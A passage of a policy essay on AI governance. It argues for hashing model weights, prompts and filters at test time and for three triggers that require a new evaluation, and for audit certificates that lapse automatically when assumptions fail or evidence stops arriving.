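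In thirty days, a company can fine-tune a model again, rewrite its system prompt or replace a filter, perhaps in response to what the testers found. The released model could then be safer than the tested one, or simply different. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so the public can't tell whether officials record what they tested.

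The government could close much of this gap by hashing the weights, prompt and filters on the day of the test and asking for a matching attestation report at release. The company would have to explain any mismatch, and officials could repeat only the tests that the change might affect. Officials could also use the same record to check whether a model that returns after a forced withdrawal is the one the government withdrew.

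### Triggers for a new evaluation

Abraham and Bucknall want to replace vague terms such as "substantial modification" with three triggers, each with its own duty:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on benchmarks or in refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full evaluation |
| Drift | A measurable shift in answers to a large set of prompts | Update the documentation |
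| Component | A change to a prompt, filter, tool, routing rule or similar part | Log and disclose it within a fixed time |

The component trigger fills a gap in the Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models, which measure a modification mainly by the computing power used to train it. Deleting a safety instruction from the system prompt requires no training, but it could do more harm than weeks of fine-tuning.

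This trigger is also the easiest to enforce. An authority that receives attestation reports can compare each new measurement with the provider's log, and an unlogged change would be a clear violation. For the other two triggers, someone has to run the tests to find out whether the duty applies. It therefore makes sense to run a short set of tests after every component change, and the full evaluation if the results are bad.

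Abraham and Bucknall do not specify the thresholds, and any fixed threshold gives providers an incentive to stay just below it. Ten updates that each shift refusals by 1 percent could each pass a 5 percent limit but together shift refusals by 10 percent. The authority should measure each update against the assessed version as well as the previous one. Abraham and Bucknall also warn that providers may tune their systems to the reference tests, and suggest changing the questions regularly or keeping some secret.

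### Certificates that lapse

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that audit findings should state the assumptions they depend on and expire automatically when a key assumption fails. They would combine occasional deep reviews of slow-moving matters, such as a company's safety culture, with extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents. Automated monitoring would track changes in configuration and model behaviour.

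This is a better default than a certificate that stays valid until someone withdraws it. Under the EU Act, a notified body's certificate can last four or five years, and the body can suspend it only after learning of a problem.

An automatic lapse has the same weakness if it depends on the operator to report the change. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible. In their scheme, auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. At the levels available now, an operator that secretly swapped its model might keep a valid certificate because nobody had noticed that an assumption had failed.

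The certificate should therefore also lapse when evidence stops arriving, as trust in a single machine does under MITRE's framework. An authority could make it valid only while every declared server reports an approved measurement and no report is more than a day old. Saparning's licences expire and can be revoked, but their hash identifies the audit file, so they would need a measurement of the running system to work this way.

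To avoid discouraging urgent repairs, the authority could approve routine changes in advance, as the FDA does, and accept the paperwork for emergency fixes afterward, as Nevada does for slot machines.

The authority also has to decide what happens when an approval lapses. Switching off a hospital's triage system because a report is late could harm more patients than leaving it on. For such systems, a lapse should alert the hospital and remove the authority's endorsement, but a person should decide whether to stop using the system.
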